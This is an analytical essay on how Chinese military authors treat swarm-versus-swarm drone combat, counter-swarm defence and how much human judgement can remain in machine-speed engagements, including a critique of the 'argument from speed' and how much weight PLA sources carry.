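# Swarm-versus-swarm combat and machine-speed engagement in Chinese military analysis

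## Swarms, counter-swarm defence and where a human can stand in the decision

In swarm-versus-swarm combat, one side uses a group of coordinated drones to intercept, break up or destroy another such group. Chinese military authors discuss it as part of the broader subject of defence against drone swarms. They repeatedly ask whether a person can still judge each strike when there may be a second or less to do so.

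*China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes a drill shown on 4 October 2026 by CCTV, China's state broadcaster. A brigade of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, detected a dense drone swarm on radar, approaching at very low altitude. Its counter-drone units used lasers to dazzle the drones and microwaves to disrupt their formation. The brigade then launched interceptor drones against those that got through and fired anti-aircraft guns at the rest. When interceptors meet attackers, a person or a computer must assign each interceptor a target. Ten interceptors can be paired with ten attackers in 3,628,800 ways. Software can find a good pairing in a fraction of a second, and few officers would want to do this by hand. Whether an officer must still give permission before the interceptors strike is a separate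 and much harder question.

### What counts as a swarm

Chinese authors use the word "swarm" for several quite different things. Zhang and Wang (2021) sorted them into three types in *当无人机拥有群体智能,会有怎样的作战优势?*, an article in the military newspaper PLA Daily on what drones gain from collective intelligence.

In a pseudo-swarm, people on the ground fly several drones separately, and the drones exchange no information. In 2016, the US Navy simulated several hundred such attacks against Aegis, the air-defence system on its warships. When eight drones attacked together, an average of 2.8 got past the defences by numbers alone.

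In a centralised swarm, the drones take instructions from a command centre on the ground and have no contact with each other. Zhang and Wang cite an American test of November 2020 in which ground software steered a group of Avenger drones for about two hours. The weakness is the radio link, since the whole group is useless once an enemy cuts it. Zhang and Wang also classify the thirteen fixed-wing drones that attacked a Russian air base in Syria in 2018 as a centralised swarm. The Russians used electronic warfare and gunfire against them, captured six and shot down seven.

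A distributed swarm has no central controller. Its drones coordinate by sharing information with one another. In a test that Zhang and Wang date to 2017, three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones that coordinated this way. Zhang and Wang expect military development to go mainly in this direction, and they borrow the mechanics from animals. Each drone observes its neighbours and adjusts, as a fish does in a shoal, until the group agrees on heading and formation, so a change spreads through the group in a wave. Follower drones can also keep to the path of a lead drone that has better sensors, as wolves follow a pack leader. A simulated repelling force switches on when two drones come too close.

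A swarm in the useful sense is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions. This includes both the distributed type and the centralised type, in which the information meets in the command centre, but excludes the pseudo-swarm. Many writers are less strict. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a survey of Chinese writing for the American research organisation CNA, quotes a 2022 article in the *Journal of Ordnance Equipment Engineering* that repeats the figure of 2.8 drones out of eight as proof that drone swarms can attack warships. The simulations appear to be the same ones, but analysts disagree about whether they show a real swarm. By September 2026 the state-owned electronics group CETC, which builds swarms itself, had put interaction between drones at the centre of its definition. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian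 sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that CETC also warned readers that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being of much use in combat.

The choice between central and distributed control does not settle who decides on a strike. In the Avenger test, software worked out the best plan, so a central controller need not be human. A distributed swarm could find and follow a target unaided and still wait for a person's permission to hit it. If the enemy jams its link to the ground, the swarm can carry on operating, but it cannot receive the operator's approval to strike.

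### Counter-swarm defence

Counter-swarm defence covers everything a defender does to detect, disrupt or destroy an attacking swarm, whether or not the defender has its own swarm. One example is a truck-mounted jammer that blocks the attackers' navigation signals. Ditter found that Chinese authors writing in technical journals in 2023 and 2024 divide the work into four functions: detection, "soft kill" (jamming, deceiving or blinding the drones), "hard kill" (physically destroying them) and camouflage. They list armed drone swarms as a means of hard kill, along with conventional air-defence munitions, lasers and microwave weapons.

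Swarm-versus-swarm combat is therefore one method within counter-swarm defence. Twenty interceptors that divide thirty attackers among themselves by radio would be an example, but twenty interceptors each flown by its own pilot would not. Whether a drill like the one in October 2026 qualifies depends on the software on board.

Defenders can also partly control how many split-second decisions they face. Huanqiu's *从整体上防抗无人机“蜂群”*, an article on resisting a swarm as a whole, blames much of the defenders' trouble on their habit of treating a swarm as a crowd of single drones and shooting at them one by one. It recommends attacking what the swarm depends on: the "mother ship" that carries it, its command posts and its communications. A commander who finds the mother ship early has one target to approve and probably minutes to decide, but drones that have already launched remain the hard cases.

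### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the pace of a fight with the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. An interceptor drone observes when its camera picks up a moving dot, orients when its software classes the dot as hostile and works out where it is heading, decides when it selects that target from among its neighbours, and acts when it steers into it. Boyd argued that the side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage, because the slower side keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

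With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each strike, so an interceptor locks on to an attacker and waits until an operator presses a key. With a human *on* the loop, the interceptors attack without approval, but an operator watches and can stop a strike, for example by calling off an interceptor that is heading for a friendly aircraft. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody approves or stops strikes after launch, and the interceptors ram whatever their software classes as hostile.

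An operator who must approve each target individually can quickly run out of time. Suppose two groups of drones start a kilometre apart and fly at each other, each at 40 metres per second. They meet after 12.5 seconds. A single operator with ten attackers to approve has 1.25 seconds for each, which leaves no time for the interceptors to react. An operator who only supervises, but has to notice a wrong choice and cancel it within the same second, does not have much of a veto either. Earlier detection, more operators or approving targets in batches would ease the time pressure, though it is debatable how much judgement goes into approving a batch.

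The three labels apply to individual decisions, and a single operation involves many. Here the decision is the engagement, which runs from choosing a particular target to striking it and does not include planning. A commander may choose the area, the hour and the kind of target, order the launch, and then take no part in any engagement. So an author who insists that humans remain in command and another who expects machines to pick the targets may be describing the same system. Authority delegated in advance is a borderline case, because a human commander gives permission to strike within set limits of area, time or target, but does so before the fight, when no one knows which drones will appear.

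Leaving the decision to attack to software is easier to defend when an interceptor is ramming another drone than when the target is troops, because ramming a drone normally kills nobody. That argument fails if the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese interest in swarms rests on a broader idea, intelligentized warfare, which is the PLA's term for war shaped by artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. PLA theorists divide military history into "forms of war" according to the main technical features of the weapons. Mechanized war came first, followed by "informatized" war, which depends on sensors, networks and data, and now intelligentized war. When Finkelstein (2021) described the PLA's reforms in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, intelligentized war still lay in the future. Four years later, Ditter reported that PLA analysts believed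 the new era had begun but still disagreed about which weapons and methods would win in it. The PLA's official dictionary already covered machine autonomy in 2011. It defines an intelligent weapon as one that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, detect and destroy targets autonomously, but the definition, which Elsa Kania quotes in China Brief's *Swarms at War*, doesn't specify who gives permission. Some theorists predict a battlefield singularity, the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the pace of combat decisions. Others are more cautious, including specialists from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institution, who wrote in 2024 that uncrewed equipment was not yet ready to replace most soldiers.

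### How much weight the Chinese sources carry

The PLA publishes a great deal, but Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, warned analysts against taking it at face value. The documents that could answer the question directly are not public. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, issued and publicised new guidelines on joint operations. Finkelstein read 37 articles about them, found that they mostly repeated official wording, and judged the text of the guidelines to be "controlled if not classified". Outsiders therefore do not know whether the guidelines contain a rule about drones that choose their own targets. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, advises readers to treat Chinese analyses and media reports above all as communication with the Party leadership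 or on its behalf.

The most authoritative open texts are those that state an institution's views, such as the government's defence white papers and *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that the Academy of Military Sciences revises periodically. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* advises distrusting analysts who prefer *Unrestricted Warfare*, a well-known book by two PLA colonels, to that textbook. The reason, according to CIMSEC's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, is that the textbook is generally authoritative, while officers who publish grand theories often speak only for themselves. Even so, the textbook is teaching material for senior officers, not doctrine, although it probably draws on closed documents.

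PLA Daily comes next, but there the byline matters. It is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission and, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), engages in no commercial business. When its commentators explain a speech by Xi Jinping, as in a series summarised in CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, they convey the leadership's line. The publication of a signed essay on tactics, such as Zhang and Wang's article, shows only that an officer is permitted to hold that view.

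Such essays can still matter later. New rules on military theory came into force in March 2026, and *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) describes how they work. Units report to their superiors where existing theory is inadequate, researchers compete for projects, and panels of experts and likely users judge the results. PLA Daily's coverage of the rules included complaints about researchers setting their own agendas and exaggerating their findings. The PLA uses theory to develop doctrine but does not think highly of all of it. An idea that appears in PLA Daily year after year deserves more attention than a single striking essay.

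Journals of the military academies carry longer and more technical arguments. They are good evidence of which problems PLA researchers are working on, and sometimes of how far they have got. In 2020, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote in its journal that Chinese research on swarms was still at the theoretical stage. As with newspaper articles, readers can easily overcount journal articles by mistaking several by the same people for independent sources. Much of Ditter's account of defences at different ranges comes from a 2024 article by Xie Weipeng, Wu Tong and Qi Tongshuai. The same three, at PLA Unit 63893 in Luoyang, published *Research on Anti-UAV Cluster Technology* (2025) in a different journal.

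Defence-industry journals call for even more caution, because their sponsors often make the weapons. NORINCO, China's largest state-owned arms group, sponsors *Weapon*, in which a 2023 article compared Chinese swarm research with American work and called the Chinese progress "quite encouraging". These journals are more useful for technical detail than for overall judgements. Accounts of foreign wars in all these publications also need checking. Zhang and Wang attribute the 2018 thirteen-drone raid in Syria to the Syrian opposition, while a 2022 article in the industry magazine *Space Exploration* attributes it to Islamic State.

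Patents are evidence of who is trying to invent what, but they do not show that a device works or that the PLA has bought it. Writing in China Brief in 2017, Kania used patents and published research to identify seven companies and universities working on swarms. The US Air Force's China research institute later published a *Survey of PRC Drone Swarm Inventions*.

State television shows equipment that exists and soldiers training with it, which no essay can do, but it shows only what the PLA lets it film. The footage also reveals little about who decides, because an interceptor looks the same taking off whether an operator has approved its target or software has chosen it.

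## The argument from speed in Chinese military theory

The usual case for taking people out of a fight between swarms rests on speed. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In a clash between swarms, decisions fall due faster than people can make them.
2. The side that waits for a person to decide loses.
3. Therefore people cannot make the decisions.

Few Chinese authors state the argument this explicitly. Most assert one of the premises in passing, often in a sentence about the OODA loop, and move on to what the PLA ought to build. The argument is weak because the word "decisions" is ambiguous. If a decision means permission for a single shot, the premises show only that nobody approves each shot. An officer may still watch the fight and call it off, or may have set limits before launch on where the interceptors can fly and what they can hit. The stronger conclusion is that no human judgement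 governs the engagement, either during the fight or through limits set beforehand. Speed alone does not support this conclusion, because a limit that an officer sets an hour before the fight takes no time during it.

### From AlphaGo to the OODA loop

The PLA's interest in machine decision-making owes a good deal to the March 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, reports that Chinese officers held high-level seminars on the match and that influential strategists took it as proof that a machine could do the kind of analysis that war demands. One commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison overstates what the machine achieved, because Go players, unlike commanders, see the whole board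 and take turns.

Days after the match, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published an article on the military's news site about AI changing the rules of the game. Kania draws on it for the idea of a battlefield singularity. In Kania's summary, AI and the merging of human and machine bring about this singularity by speeding up decisions and operations. Commanders then have to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they keep ultimate authority. Machines become the main fighters, while people plan, administer and command.

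So the most dramatic term in this literature came with the weak conclusion. Kania attributes the prediction to "certain PLA thinkers", but the notes to the passage explaining it lead only to Chen. That is thin evidence for any claim about what the PLA as a whole expects.

Other authors approached the question of speed through command systems. Kania points to a 2016 analysis of Deep Green, an American research programme, by Hu Xiaofeng, a major general who works on war simulation at the PLA's National Defence University. Deep Green's designers wanted software that would help the commander, not replace him, by predicting how a battle might develop and offering options quickly enough to stay ahead of the enemy's decisions. In 2018, Hu and Rong Ming published an article on the questions that research into intelligentized warfare should address.

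By 2020 the OODA loop was a common theme in PLA Daily. On 9 April that year, Zhang Qixin's essay discussed what happens when the loop "meets" intelligentization. Later that month, another contributor to PLA Daily (2020) wrote that electronic information now runs round the loop automatically at the speed of light, and that war had entered an age in which finding a target means destroying it. Signals do travel that fast, but this leaves open how long a person needs to judge what they mean.

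In February 2020, a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that informatized war has people in the loop, while intelligentized war has "data in the loop". The slogan sounds more radical than it is. The accompanying passage is about gathering and sorting information from satellites, drones and other sensors, which the contributor wanted machines to do with people assisting, and it does not discuss permission to fire.

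The fullest version of the argument comes from two civilians, Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes the form of war, Jia and Wang (2020) examine each step of the observe-orient-decide-act loop. Better sensors and software speed up observing. Software also speeds up orienting, since it can assemble a picture of the battlefield from far more data than a crew can read. Acting gets faster too. But in a modern fighter, deciding still falls mainly to the pilot, whose physiology sets a limit, so the human decision becomes the weak link. Software could, in theory, share in or even lead that step and send the result straight to the weapons. Jia and Wang argue that once one side's loop runs much faster than the other's, the slower side can no longer follow the fight and its whole system collapses.

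Jia and Wang's evidence comes from simulated air combat. In 2016 a University of Cincinnati program that could run on a 35-dollar computer beat experienced pilots. In 2020 an AI system beat a US Air Force pilot five to nil in a contest set up by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI has become stronger since. But a simulated dogfight has a clear score and a known opponent, so neither side had to work out whether the other aircraft was an airliner. Jia and Wang themselves say that this kind of software excels where the boundaries are clear, the rules explicit and the value of an outcome easy to measure.

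Jia and Wang also qualify their conclusion. They note in a footnote that, at the time of writing, a swarm of uncrewed craft still needed a decision from a person in a crewed one. They expect AI to affect mainly battles and campaigns, and they leave strategic decisions to people because not all the factors in those decisions can be turned into data. They also criticize other scholars for leaping from AlphaGo to a science-fiction "intelligent war".

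### Whether there is time to decide

In May 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that a full OODA cycle had fallen from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones that could both find and strike a target brought it close to real time. The contributor concluded that decisions based on commanders' experience alone now look dull and slow.

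The figures cover the whole cycle, and an officer's decision can account for very little of the three days in 1991. Reports also had to go up to a headquarters, orders had to come down, and an aircraft had to reach the target. A drone with both a camera and a missile removes the hand-over between scout and shooter, but its operator can still choose whether to fire. The series therefore shows that the delays around the decision have shrunk, but it cannot be extended to zero to rule out a role for a person, because it does not show how short the decision itself can become. The word "alone" also matters, because a commander whose experience is too slow on its own may need better software rather than a replacement.

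A clash between swarms does shorten the time for the decision itself. Ten attackers a kilometre away left a single operator 1.25 seconds for each, and a larger swarm can leave less even when it starts further away. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that don't come from a Chinese source, that two swarms start 2 km apart and fly toward each other at 100 km/h each. They meet after 36 seconds, so an officer who has to approve 48 targets one after another has 0.75 seconds for each.

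Nobody can look at a radar track, consider what else it might be and give permission in three-quarters of a second, 48 times running. For one person approving one shot at a time, the premise about time holds. It is less robust than it looks, though:

- At five seconds per target, which is still brisk, one officer gets through seven of the 48 before the swarms meet. Seven officers working side by side get through all of them.
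- One officer can manage all 48 at the same pace if the radar picks up the enemy at a little over 13 km instead of 2 km.
- An officer who has to answer only one question, whether to attack this swarm at all, has the full 36 seconds.

Some of these ways around the time limit are less effective than they appear. The interceptors need part of the 36 seconds to climb and manoeuvre, so a last-moment approval is useless. Seven officers would have to avoid approving the same drone twice. Small, low-flying drones may be detected late, and how much warning a defender gets at each range is a question of counter-swarm tactics. Still, by this arithmetic the shortage of time is severe for a single shot and much milder for the clash as a whole, which is the difference between the weak conclusion and the strong one.

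### What a delay costs

Jia and Wang argue that delay is harmful because the slower side collapses, but they do not calculate how long a delay would cause this. Lanchester's equations, a simple model of combat from the First World War, allow a rough test.

Let A and B be the numbers of drones still flying on each side, and let k be the rate at which one drone destroys enemy drones. For aimed fire:

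dA/dt = −kB  
dB/dt = −kA

Suppose two sides have A and B drones, and each side loses drones at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, so that dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA. Multiplying the first equation by 2A and the second by 2B shows that A² and B² both shrink at the rate 2kAB, so A² − B² stays constant for as long as both sides fire. This result is known as Lanchester's square law, under which fighting strength grows with the square of the number of units.

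In another illustrative example, each side has 50 drones and k is 0.05 per second, so each drone destroys one opponent every 20 seconds on average. One side fires at once, while the other waits five seconds for a person's approval. During the wait, the first side destroys 2.5 drones a second, or 12.5 in all, and loses none. The two-sided fight then starts at 50 against 37.5. About 19 seconds later, the side that waited has no drones left and the other has about 33 (the square root of 50² − 37.5²).

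If both sides had fired at once, neither would have won. Five seconds of hesitation turned an even match into a rout, which is the most persuasive case for the premise about waiting.

Much of that result comes from the model's assumptions. Every drone can see and hit every surviving enemy and switch targets without delay, and no two drones waste fire on the same opponent. The two sides are equally capable, and neither retreats, runs out of ammunition or sends reinforcements. No software mistakes a friend for an enemy. The model also allows fractions of a drone and leaves out chance.

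The most important assumption in the calculation is that the enemy is already in range and shooting when the officer begins the five-second decision. If the officer instead gives a single approval during the 36-second approach, the five-second delay does no harm. A defender therefore has time to ask for approval if it detects the swarm early, but not if it comes under surprise attack.

The model also describes drones that shoot, but many interceptors ram their targets, and each hit then normally destroys one drone on each side. Twelve early hits would leave 38 against 38, which is an even match. The delay could still do harm by letting attackers through to a ship or a command post, but that harm would not result from the square law.

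Even in the model, a side can make up for its delay with more drones. With 63 instead of 50, it still narrowly outnumbers the enemy when the wait is over. With 75, it wins and has 37 or 38 left. Making up for the delay through better shooting is harder, because each drone would have to be 78 per cent more effective than its opponent, and five seconds' thought is unlikely to produce that large an improvement. The delay matters less when killing is slower. If each drone needs 200 seconds to destroy an opponent, the side that waits loses barely more than one drone during the wait. The side that fired first still wins in the model, with 11 left, but only after about seven minutes, which gives a commander time to respond.

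### Massed drones under human strategy

Chinese authors who invoke Lanchester do so mainly to argue for the value of numbers. Jia and Wang use the square law to argue that cheap drones multiply firepower. They call the growth exponential, but a square law gives quadratic growth, which is slower. An article in PLA Daily on 17 March 2026 based a theory of victory on the same law. According to *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026), a commentary for the US Army War College, the article argues that the pursuit of peak performance has made weapons more expensive to develop, produce and maintain. Small, cheap, mass-produced drones that share information can win by numbers instead, it argues, provided that factories keep costs down and logistics keep up the supply. McCauley suspects that the war in Ukraine and Iran's response to American and Israeli operations influenced the article,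 though it mentions neither.

These writers note that morale, command and training also shape combat but are hard to count, and that drones make up for some of these qualities because they suffer neither fatigue nor stress. Yet they keep people for strategic judgement, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. The last role is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. People can choose objectives days before a battle, but an officer who is to respond to a sudden development in a swarm clash must at least be watching, and under the argument from speed people are too slow to handle such developments.

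McCauley adds that other PLA writers on intelligentized warfare insist on the human role in the same way, and that this raises doubts about how much autonomy the PLA will allow. These statements may be sincere or a formality. A writer for the Party's army has good reason to affirm that people decide wars, and doing so commits the writer to nothing as long as nobody asks which decisions people must make.

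An earlier PLA Daily essay on uncrewed forces and the forces that counter them predicts that people's work in the loop will shrink greatly as the technology improves, and that whichever side falls behind in intelligent methods will be at a disadvantage. It also holds that crewed and uncrewed forces working together will remain the most effective arrangement for a long time, because crewed forces have a better grasp of the rhythm of war. For defence, it recommends faster warning and assessment, smarter interception and a new capability to fight drones with drones. All of this is compatible with a person on the loop, since the essay predicts that human work will shrink, not that it will disappear.

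Chinese analysts still expect combat to become faster. In January 2026 Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming, of the National Defence University, wrote in *Science and Technology Daily* that drones would routinely fight drones. They expected a much faster tempo, a growing contest between algorithms and deep changes in command.

### How far the authors go

Iida Masafumi's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, first published in Japanese in 2020, is the best guide to the range of opinion in the years when the argument took shape. Iida, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, worked largely from articles in PLA Daily and similar publications. The prevailing view was that uncrewed systems would do the fighting at the front while people withdrew to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. Most writers also expected people and AI to make command decisions together,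 but Iida found no consensus on how to divide the work, or even on a term for joint decisions.

The clearest description of people commanding from the rear is in a 2018 article by Li Fenglei and colleagues from a research institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker. In their "machine-led warfare", people set strategy and run the campaign, and machines carry out the tactics. This implies at least the weak conclusion, because a commander who runs a campaign from the rear is not approving individual shots. Moving people to the rear does not determine whether that commander can still halt a particular engagement.

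Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, went further in PLA Daily in April 2019. They divided command into tactical, campaign and strategic levels, and included choosing targets and permitting attacks in the tactical level. They argued that AI reacts so much faster than people that it should hold command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, so that slow human reactions do not cause failures. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of the work, such as planning and allocating resources. Humans had to keep command of strategy, above all the decisions to start and end combat and the control of weapons that could kill on a large scale.

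Under this scheme, machines would presumably handle swarm-versus-swarm combat, since intercepting a swarm is a form of air defence. Software would both choose the target and give permission to engage it. Of the writers Iida discusses, these three come closest to deriving the strong conclusion from speed, but they stop short of it by making exceptions. They say people should command directly, even at the tactical level, where an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. Somebody therefore has to judge which engagements qualify. Almost any clash between major powers would be politically sensitive, and a sky full of decoys, friendly drones and civilian aircraft is surely complex. Read broadly, the exceptions would cover almost every engagement.

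Li Minghai of the National Defence University did reach the strong conclusion and extended it to strategy, forecasting in 2019 "neural network decisions" with no human involvement. But speed plays little part in this forecast, which depends on AI gaining deeper self-awareness and learning to make strategic decisions. Until then, Li leaves decisions that require some artistry to people.

Dong Jianmin drew a much milder conclusion from the premise about time. In *China National Defense Daily* in 2019, Dong argued that the human brain and senses cannot absorb the mass of changing information on a battlefield, so decisions by commanders alone come too late to be useful. Dong's remedy was software that analyses the situation and prompts the commander to decide, which keeps people involved in the decision.

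Opponents of the argument from speed did not always address it directly. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces maintained that people stay at the core of the OODA loop because machines cannot surpass human creativity and flexibility. That may be a reason to want a person in charge, but it does not address the objection that a person with only 0.75 seconds has little time to be creative.

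Some of the apparent disagreement arises because authors were describing different things. In January 2020 Xu Chunlei and Yang Wenzhe, each time with a third author, published two articles a week apart in PLA Daily that they evidently considered consistent. One was about what would not change in intelligentized warfare, and Iida lists it among the texts that stress the human role. The other was about what would change, and it described a "command brain" that joins human and machine in a single decision.

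Writers on other weapons made the human role depend on the target. A contributor to PLA Daily wrote in March 2021 that people must decide whether, when and how to carry out a precision strike, because the targets are special and strategically important. After that, AI can take over much of the control, and commanders can vary how closely they stay involved once the weapon is in flight. This is the weak conclusion, with a human decision required first. But the reason given, the target's importance, hardly applies to a cheap drone, so the passage gives little support for keeping human judgement in a clash between swarms.

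These positions reflect different guesses about the technology. Iida observes that writers who expect AI to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon tend to see intelligentized warfare as a complete break, while those who expect slower progress see AI as an aid to human thinking. Wu Minwen, for example, described intelligentization in a November 2019 PLA Daily article as the advanced stage of informatization, and Jia and Wang prefer to speak of informatization plus specialised intelligence. AI has since progressed much faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against the gradualists on capability but does not settle who should hold authority over a strike.

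### Fast decisions on false data

The argument from speed assumes that the faster decision is also good enough. Several PLA Daily writers doubted this. In April 2021 one contributor warned about false data in an essay that also predicted machines would identify targets, plan their actions and strike on their own. Taken by itself, that prediction is the strong conclusion stated as a forecast. To mislead the Germans before the Normandy landings, the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and dropped two tons of bombs there for every ton on Normandy. Even Rommel failed to predict where they would land. The contributor expected this kind of deception to spread from people to machines.

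In swarm combat, an attacker who learns what the defender's software classes as a hostile drone can send cheap decoys that fit the description, or disguise the real attackers so that they don't. A person approving each target might notice that something is wrong, but software that picks 48 targets in a second can make the same mistake 48 times before anyone notices. Speed is therefore useful only if the enemy has not already worked out how the system decides.

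The most direct criticism appeared in PLA Daily in May 2020, under a heading for contested views. Its writer accepts much of the argument from speed but sees that speed as a danger. The writer argues that faster AI decisions leave the opponent less time to react, which makes both sides more tempted to strike first. Human supervision may weaken greatly or even disappear, from the tactical level to the strategic. Algorithms that depend on large amounts of data remain vulnerable to data poisoning, and several AI systems on one battlefield can interfere with each other and cause accidents. States pursue military AI despite these risks because they are afraid to fall behind, which the writer calls a prisoner's dilemma.

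That comparison suggests that even if whichever side waits loses, both sides may end up worse off when neither waits, which the premise about waiting leaves out. A commander in the middle of a battle cannot change this, but governments could, at least in principle, by agreeing on limits beforehand. The writer, though, mainly fears automated decisions at the strategic level, where a misjudgement could be devastating. A clash between two swarms of cheap drones over open sea is a smaller risk, unless it starts a war.

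### Kania's judgement of 2017

The strong conclusion circulates outside China partly because of Kania. In 2017 Kania judged that the PLA might prove less averse than the American military to taking people out of the loop, because PLA authors openly discussed the possibility, had written relatively little about legal and ethical limits, and seemed less attached to keeping people fully in the loop. Kania qualified this inference about willingness, writing that the PLA was still at an early stage of speculation and experiment, that a consensus was unlikely, and that an imminent move to "full" autonomy seemed improbable.

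Kania also saw that the PLA's command habits could either encourage or discourage delegation to AI. Senior officers tend to keep authority at the top, and some use modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. AI might appeal to such officers as a way around subordinates they do not trust. But a leadership that is reluctant to delegate to subordinates may be just as reluctant to delegate to software, especially in an army that answers to the Party and worries about anything that might escape its control.

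Kania made this judgement nine years ago, before most of the texts in this debate existed, and the later texts do not all support it. The 2019 proposal from the Academy of Military Sciences, which would give machines authority over air defence, supports it. The 2026 article on winning by quantity does not, even though its authors had a strong incentive to play down the human role.

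## Counter-swarm defence in Chinese newspapers and journals

Theorists of machine-speed combat mostly describe a clash that has already started. Chinese authors who write about stopping a swarm begin earlier, with a defender who still has to find the drones, reach them and keep enough ammunition for the next wave. Much of their advice would give the defender more time, but they seldom discuss who should make decisions in that time.

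### Why ordinary air defence struggles

The July 2022 PLA Daily article on resisting a swarm as a whole opens by reporting that, in foreign simulations, defenders with traditional sensors and air-defence systems often could not see the drones clearly, shoot them all down or afford to keep trying.

Small drones are hard to detect, largely for physical reasons. Sun Dawei, Li Daochun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Development of Counter-UAS Technologies in Low-Altitude Airspace* that these drones, mostly made of carbon fibre and composites, return a weak radar echo that is hard to tell from a bird's. Microphones pick up the rotors only within a few hundred metres. Radio receivers can detect drones up to about 2 km away, but they miss a drone that flies itself and transmits nothing. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, the top of the speed range given in the paper, covers those 2 km in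 40 seconds. The paper is about civil security, but small drones return the same weak echo to battlefield radar.

The best-known figure on shooting down enough drones in a swarm is that, in simulations, an average of 2.8 out of eight got past Aegis. It comes from an article by Guo Cui and colleagues that Ditter quotes, a different 2022 article from the July one. Guo and colleagues credited the simulations to the US Naval Postgraduate School. Aegis stopped an average of 5.2 drones in them, or 65 per cent, yet a 2019 People's Daily article, also citing American simulations, called it unable to deal with swarms.

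The average does not show how the ship would do in a larger raid. Against 20 drones, it would let 15 through if it can stop only about five per raid, but seven if it always stops 65 per cent. The average also does not show why drones got through. Late detection, slow guns and slow officers can all let drones through, and only slow officers would be a reason to take people out of the decision.

In an extreme example of the cost problem from Defense One (2025), an American ally shot down a 200-dollar drone with a Patriot missile that cost just over 3 million dollars, about 15,000 times as much. Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong, in a July 2021 feature for PLA Daily, make a weaker comparison between a Predator drone at about 3 million dollars and an F-22 fighter at about 123 million. Those prices show that drones are cheaper than fighters, but not how much it costs to stop a drone. Their better argument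 is that a defender who cannot tell where an attack will come from, or what its target is, has to mobilise warning networks, interceptors, guns and jammers together.

A Patriot missile may still be worth firing at a drone that would otherwise destroy an expensive radar. But a swarm can use up the stock of missiles, so defenders have good reason to want large numbers of cheap interceptors. Using so many makes it even harder for an officer to approve every launch, which is possible with 3-million-dollar missiles because there are so few, but not when hundreds of cheap drones arrive within minutes.

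Chinese engineers also thought that defence was falling behind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Development status and outlook of UAV clusters and anti-UAV clusters*, judged that counter-swarm technology lagged seriously behind swarms. Most of them worked for an institute of NORINCO, an arms maker that stands to gain from such a gap. But Zhang Pengfei, Cheng Wenzheng and colleagues (2024), most of them at a university, also found a lag. Wang Huatian, Huang Hongsheng and colleagues (2024) designed a simulation framework around the PLA's shortcomings in close-range defence against swarms.

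### Attacking the swarm as a whole

The July 2022 article recommends attacking what the swarm depends on, starting with the mother ship. Small drones have limited range and endurance, so an attacker usually needs a large carrier to bring them forward and direct them from outside the defended area. The author wants these strikes to be part of a wider joint campaign that also hits the swarm's navigation support, so that any drones already launched have to fight alone.

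A defender facing a swarm in the air aims to break it up. Jamming the drones' navigation and their radio links with one another makes them stray off course and lose coordination. False targets can cause the swarm to divide, especially if the defender has spread its real forces over a wide area. The author's most ambitious proposal is "many against many" (以多制多), in which a superior defending swarm weaves through the attackers, harassing them and ramming some to disrupt their formation. It can then split up the attackers, surround them and destroy them.

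An officer could order a formation disrupted with a single decision, because the target is the group. Destroying the remnants requires a separate targeting decision for each drone, and the author does not say who makes those decisions. The wider plan has the same problem, because it breaks the swarm into unconnected individuals so that defenders can intercept them by zone, layer and type. This brings back the drone-by-drone shooting the author set out to avoid, though against a weaker enemy.

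Cutting the links is also less effective against drones that hardly need them. In *2025年无人机热点回眸*, a review of drone developments in 2025, Duan, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose drones flew through forests at 20 metres per second using only onboard sensors and could coordinate without communicating. Sun Dawei and colleagues add that drones which combine satellite navigation with cameras, radar and inertial sensors retain some ability to fly when the satellite signal fails. Against such a swarm, a defender would have to rely more on hitting the carrier early, deceiving the drones' sensors or destroying the drones.

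The July 2022 article cites foreign tests from 2019 as evidence that combined methods work. In the tests, five types of laser weapon and high-power microwave weapons, supported by other systems, intercepted all 80 drones. They stopped at most 20 at once, so the tests do not show that the same weapons could handle 80 arriving together. The tests do suggest a way to reduce the number of decisions, because permission to fire one microwave beam can cover many drones, but the beam can also damage friendly or civilian electronics in its path.

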